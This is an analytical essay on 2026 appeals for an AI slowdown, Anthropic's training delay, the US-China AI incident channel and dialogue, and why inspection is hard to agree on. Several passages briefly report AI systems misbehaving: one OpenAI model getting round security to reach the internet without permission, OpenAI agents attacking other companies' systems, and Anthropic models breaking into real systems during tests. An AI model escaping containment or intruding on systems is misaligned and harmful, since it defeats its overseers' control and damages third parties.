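Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round the company's security and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI was reacting to a failure, and would probably have done the same if nobody had mentioned competition. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz doesn't report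 that OpenAI matched Anthropic's new delay.

A waiting period delays a company by less than its full length, because research continues with the older models. Suppose each new model makes research r times as fast as the last one did. A company that waits w days before using a new model falls behind by w(1 − 1/r) days. A 14-day wait therefore sets it back about three days if r is 1.25, and seven days if r is 2. Over six generations of models, the total delay is about 17 days or 42 days, respectively.

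Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied six generations by 14 days to get 84 days, and called even this hopelessly inadequate. He notes that the figure assumes no progress happens while the company waits, so it is an upper limit for six generations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. These are the model's median estimates if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

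| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic promised | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures come from wide ranges of possible outcomes. They also come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, but the group had no obvious reason to favour the 14-day wait over the six-week delay, as its estimates do.

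Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other. He and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead, delaying its next model by six weeks could halve its lead, but the rest of the world gains almost nothing if a rival gets there first. A delay can therefore show rivals that a company is willing to give up some of its lead, yet do little for safety, so its main value may depend on whether anyone copies it.

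Häggström argues that Anthropic should not wait for others, because a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. He criticises Amodei for offering the longer waiting period only if a law binds everyone. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei replies to this kind of argument in his essay. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes AI can be built safely and because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Competitive pressure, which he wants to relieve, is therefore also one of his reasons for not stopping.

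*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened on 30 November. Many people had expected investors to punish a company that slowed down. Martin had named the market as a strong incentive against it, and AI shares had fallen in September after the chief executives called for restraint. The rise suggests that a short delay costs a strong company less than managers may fear, though one morning's trading proves little, especially as there were rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

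Anthropic faced pressure from critics as well as rivals. Nolan describes several prominent safety researchers breaking with the company over recursive self-improvement, more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics stating that it was not a safe AI company. The delay might have been aimed at these critics as much as at OpenAI.

### Releases and capability gains in October and November

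The September agreement does not seem to have slowed the industry quickly. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. That was five points above the previous record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months.

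Another measure is how well OpenAI's models predict text they haven't seen. Using data OpenAI published in November, METR calculated that this had been improving about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had between 2022 and 2025. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains, according to Constantin. The next day, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on such self-improvement. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that AI was dramatically speeding up its research.

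This is good evidence that the September appeals didn't produce an immediate slowdown, and weaker evidence that they had no effect. The companies had probably done most of the training for these models before 12 September, and decisions to delay training in the autumn would show up in models released in 2027. Capabilities might also have risen even faster without the appeals, though none of the companies has identified an October or November release that it held back because a rival had agreed to do the same.

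Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the pause as a way to let safety and security measures keep up with development. But the company can keep improving unreleased models, and after 14 days it can use them for research on their successors. A rival that sees no new Claude model in the next few months won't know whether Anthropic has slowed down or is pulling ahead in private. Fewer releases would protect the public from misuse, but would also make it harder for OpenAI or Google to trust that the race had eased, unless the evaluators inside Anthropic can tell them.

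## How Washington and Beijing answered the 2026 appeals

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked democratic governments to bring China into a slowdown, to the extent that anyone could verify its compliance. Xi Jinping was due at the White House twelve days later, so both governments had to respond quickly. The day before the essay appeared, Sam Altman had tried flattery, telling *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

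### "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

Trump dismissed the idea within two days. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were describing disasters that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep America ahead of China. The next day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put the call on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the crowd.

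Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was more polite. He accepted that AI needed some safety measures, but said Congress would not take the lead in regulating it and that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. On 15 September he said America would lose that edge under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who leads economic talks with China, thought companies should be responsible for what they create, but also wanted America to stay ahead. Qi (2026) took both men's remarks from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

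The July statement had described competitive pressure on companies as well as countries. Johnson agreed about countries. In terms of the two-player example, he saw a prisoner's dilemma between America and China, and he treated it as a reason not to slow down at all. But he assumed that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI faced no such dilemma and could safely restrain themselves. If that were true, they would not have needed to ask Washington for help.

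In a CBS interview that weekend, Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal was that China might not slow down too, which did not make Johnson's argument any harder to use. But Republicans had been making that argument for years, and would surely have made it again if Amodei had kept quiet.

China specialists expected the summit to produce talks but no slowdown. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told *Fortune* that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of the most advanced models. But he thought an agreement was "a long way" off because the two sides had not settled what role governments should play, which models to test, or how to test them. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, expected the leaders to discuss a promise not to weaponise AI, and ways to stop criminals and terrorists using it against banks or power grids.

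### The reading in China's state media

*Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published several long articles on the appeals within a week. The experts Qi cited argued that Silicon Valley's call to slow down and Washington's refusal were both meant to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that leaders who are finding it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would actually slow down.

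Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) compared what Anthropic said with what it was doing. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Reuters had revealed the company's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also recently agreed to buy computing power, including $45 billion worth from Nscale and over $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to turn a short lead into a lasting barrier. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that compulsory tests and audits would slow newcomers more than leaders, who could afford them.

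American critics had made some of the same points. Karpf had also noted the share sale, and David Sacks had called the proposal "regulatory capture". Sacks was attacking Anthropic because he wanted America to keep racing, but *Global Times* quoted him in an article about how America was trying to hold China back.

Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and had asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. An official in Beijing could reasonably take this as an offer in which both countries slow down, but China stays behind and loses access to the best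 chips.

Amodei had reason to combine these requests, because protecting America's lead makes Washington more likely to accept a slowdown. But whatever reassures American senators about that lead is likely to alarm Chinese officials, and both can read the essay. A private proposal could have used different wording for each audience.

Calling for a slowdown while demanding chip controls could backfire, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that American AI companies sincerely fear their technology, and a 70 per cent chance that they only want to protect their lead. The officials think a sincere company has a 90 per cent chance of calling for a slowdown, and a self-interested one a 60 per cent chance. Hearing the call should raise their belief in the companies' sincerity from 30 to 39 per cent. But suppose the call comes with a demand for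 chip controls, which they would expect from half of sincere callers and nine-tenths of self-interested ones. Their belief should then fall to 26 per cent, slightly below the original 30.

A company could do better by giving up something that a self-interested company would keep. Anthropic's training delay, announced in November, does this in part and counts against Ma's prediction, but nobody in Beijing can check whether the delay is real.

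### Official statements and Chinese scholars

The Chinese government's response was milder than that of the party newspapers, which do not set policy. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. Forlini presented this as a rejection of the slowdown. According to *Global Times*, however, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger America, and his quoted remarks do not mention the pace of development. He was objecting to the portrayal of AI as a race. He called for "open and inclusive" development but did not support a slowdown.

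Xi went a little further at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to make sure AI was "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

Several Chinese scholars wanted joint work on safety, and some said so in *Global Times* itself. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, warned that a winner-takes-all contest could leave the major powers without basic safeguards as the technology advanced. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher at an academy in Beijing, said no country could handle AI's problems alone. Both also criticised American policy in the same interviews, so readers looking for hostility could find it there.

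Xiao, whose criticism of the race narrative was online by May, had the most practical proposals. A government that sees a foreign AI system disrupting its networks may not know whether the disruption is an accident or an attack, and may have very little time to decide. Xiao therefore suggested that the two countries compare how they test AI, rehearse a crisis together, agree on what their technical terms mean, and set up a way to contact each other about incidents. Xiao expected sweeping agreements to be unrealistic while trust was so low, but hoped that small ones would build enough trust to manage the risks.

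None of these scholars suggested that China should slow down. Their proposals would usefully reduce the risk of a race ending in a misunderstanding, but they would leave its speed to the companies. A government can also support Xi's phrase about human control while building AI as fast as it likes.

### What the governments agreed in September

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI part of the meeting in one sentence, without details. Bessent gave more detail, saying America had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports this proposal and adds that Trump was still resisting calls to slow down, arguing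 that a slowdown would help China catch up.

Both governments published the results of the summit on 26 September, Beijing time. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The countries would establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the "next exchange" in November. "Next" presumably means that the Chinese government counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

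The White House described the same two things but called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both countries had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not necessarily about superintelligence in the usual sense.

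Nobody explained what would count as an incident. If the OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' systems had hit a Chinese bank, it would have been unclear whether America had to warn Beijing within the hour, after an investigation, or only if the bank noticed. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

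The results were modest, but some people thought they were worthwhile. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's working-level talks and crisis channels as an effort to make good relations last. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing needed a habit of talking before anything went wrong. They belong to the Institute for Security and Technology, which has long worked on crisis communications between nuclear powers, so they could be expected to value a hotline.

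### Differing accounts of the November meeting

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he hoped the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

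Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. They talked for about an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan on the agenda as well as AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two men holding hands and hugging, but they still sounded far apart on AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), while Xi again asked for human control.

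Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, described this in its Chinese-language report *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) as an agreement to draw up safety rules together. Trump did not say what the rules would be. Bessent gave a different example, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

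Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks, and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It does not mention guardrails or military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | SI Dialogue, to meet by November | AI Dialogue, "next exchange" in November |
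| Accidents (September) | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shared rules (November) | "Joint guardrails", with no details | More communication and coordination |
| Military AI (November) | Humans always involved | Not mentioned |

The September accounts differ only in vocabulary, probably because officials had negotiated a text, but the November accounts differ in substance. China may have agreed to something and left it out of a short summary, or Trump and Bessent may have described a friendly conversation as an agreement. Either way, the two countries do not have common knowledge of a rule that only one of them has announced.

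Bessent's description of the military agreement was also imprecise. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second statement would let AI choose targets on its own once a person had launched the operation. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments had confirmed it.

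It is unclear whether the new dialogue took place in November as planned. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a separate session, and Bessent did not describe one in the interview. He had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the planned exchange.

The two governments made no commitment in their dialogue to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). They also set no ceiling on the size of training runs, did not require models to be tested before release, and gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories or data centres. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Trump and Xi were due to meet again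 in Miami in mid-December.

### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

Even governments that wanted a limit would have trouble checking compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are costly for both sides and often leave neither relatively stronger. They argue that each side must see enough of the other's activities to be sure it is not cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. If the minimum inspection needed to detect cheating already reveals too much, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would honour one.

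Coe and Vaynman's three main cases are the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq in the 1990s. They estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the world over the past two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter sites used by Saddam Hussein's security services, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it was hiding weapons.

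Adding secrets to the two-player example illustrates the trade-off. In the prisoner's dilemma version, if inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, the average payoff from cheating falls from 5 to 5 − 3q. Complying gives 4, so inspectors need to catch at least a third of cheats in time to remove the advantage of cheating.

If inspection also exposes some of each side's secrets, each side loses kq whether or not it cheats, so the temptation to cheat stays the same. But joint restraint now yields only 4 − kq, and the agreement is worth signing only if that is more than the 2 each side gets from racing. If k is 3, any q between one third and two thirds works. If k is 9, the weakest inspection that would deter cheating causes a loss of 3 and leaves each side with 1, so both would rather race, even though they could detect cheating and would prefer restraint if inspection didn't expose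 their secrets.

Suppose America and China agree that nobody will use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model before 2028. A Chinese inspector visits a data centre that Anthropic uses. The inspector could count the chips and read the electricity meter without learning much that is sensitive, but couldn't tell from this whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. That would require records of what the chips had been running, and the inspector might need to repeat part of the training to check that the records were genuine. This could expose Anthropic's data and methods, and perhaps the model itself, to the Chinese government. Anthropic already accuses Chinese companies of helping that government by copying its work.

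An American inspector in China could learn how many restricted chips a data centre had obtained and whether the army was using them. America could then close the supply route. Each government therefore has something to hide even if it is complying. The side with better methods probably has more to lose, and either side can prevent a deal by refusing.

The superpowers got round this problem partly by agreeing to limit weapons that satellites could count. The 1972 agreements relied on satellite photographs, which showed that a missile launcher existed but not how the missile worked. An equivalent for AI would be a device that reported only whether a group of chips had carried out a very large training run. Both sides would need to trust that the device could not be fooled and was not a spying tool. The July signatories wanted government support for tools of this general kind.

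This account fits what the two governments agreed to. An incident channel requires no inspection, because each side decides what to report. A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is almost impossible to check, so it exposes no secrets but provides very little assurance. However, Trump said he refused to slow down because he wanted to win, not because of inspection. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe would become the main obstacle only if both governments first decided they wanted a limit.

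### How much the appeals contributed to the talks

The case for the appeals rests mostly on timing. Bessent made his proposal to China about a week after Amodei's essay. The Business Times said that the leaders, in their remarks on 24 September, jointly addressed Silicon Valley's warnings about a threat to humanity for the first time. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the summit, said that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. Without the appeals, trade and Iran might have left less time for AI.

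But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was ready to work with America to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Sina's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). The spokesman was responding to reports that Trump planned to discuss AI with Xi. The two leaders had last met in Beijing in May, before Anthropic's June post and the July statement, so they probably reached some kind of understanding before any of the 2026 appeals. Xiao had also proposed an incident channel by then.

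The content of the agreement also suggests a different cause. A channel for incidents does not relieve competitive pressure, but it is an obvious response to AI systems getting out of control. After its disclosure in July, OpenAI said on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's threshold for critical hacking ability, and on 9 September Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. These dangers would have given officials a reason to want a hotline even if no chief executive had mentioned the race.

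Trump's language did change. In mid-September he said the only guardrail needed was a clever president, and in November he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The appeals may have contributed to this change, but he uses the word "guardrails" loosely. Reuters reported that he talked on 13 September about putting guardrails in place, the day before he said none were needed.

The appeals probably brought AI more attention at the summit, and they may have hastened an agreement officials were already moving towards. There is no sign that they brought either government closer to accepting a limit on pace. They don't seem to have done much damage in Beijing either. The state press treated them as a plot, but less than a week after its longest attack on them, Xi flew to Washington and agreed to the dialogue.

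Washington's most definite new measure towards China that autumn was the tightening of chip controls on 16 November. Amodei had asked for tighter controls in the same essay in which he called for a slowdown, but many other people had been asking for them for years. Officials who wanted to win the race could tighten the controls without accepting anything he had written about slowing down.
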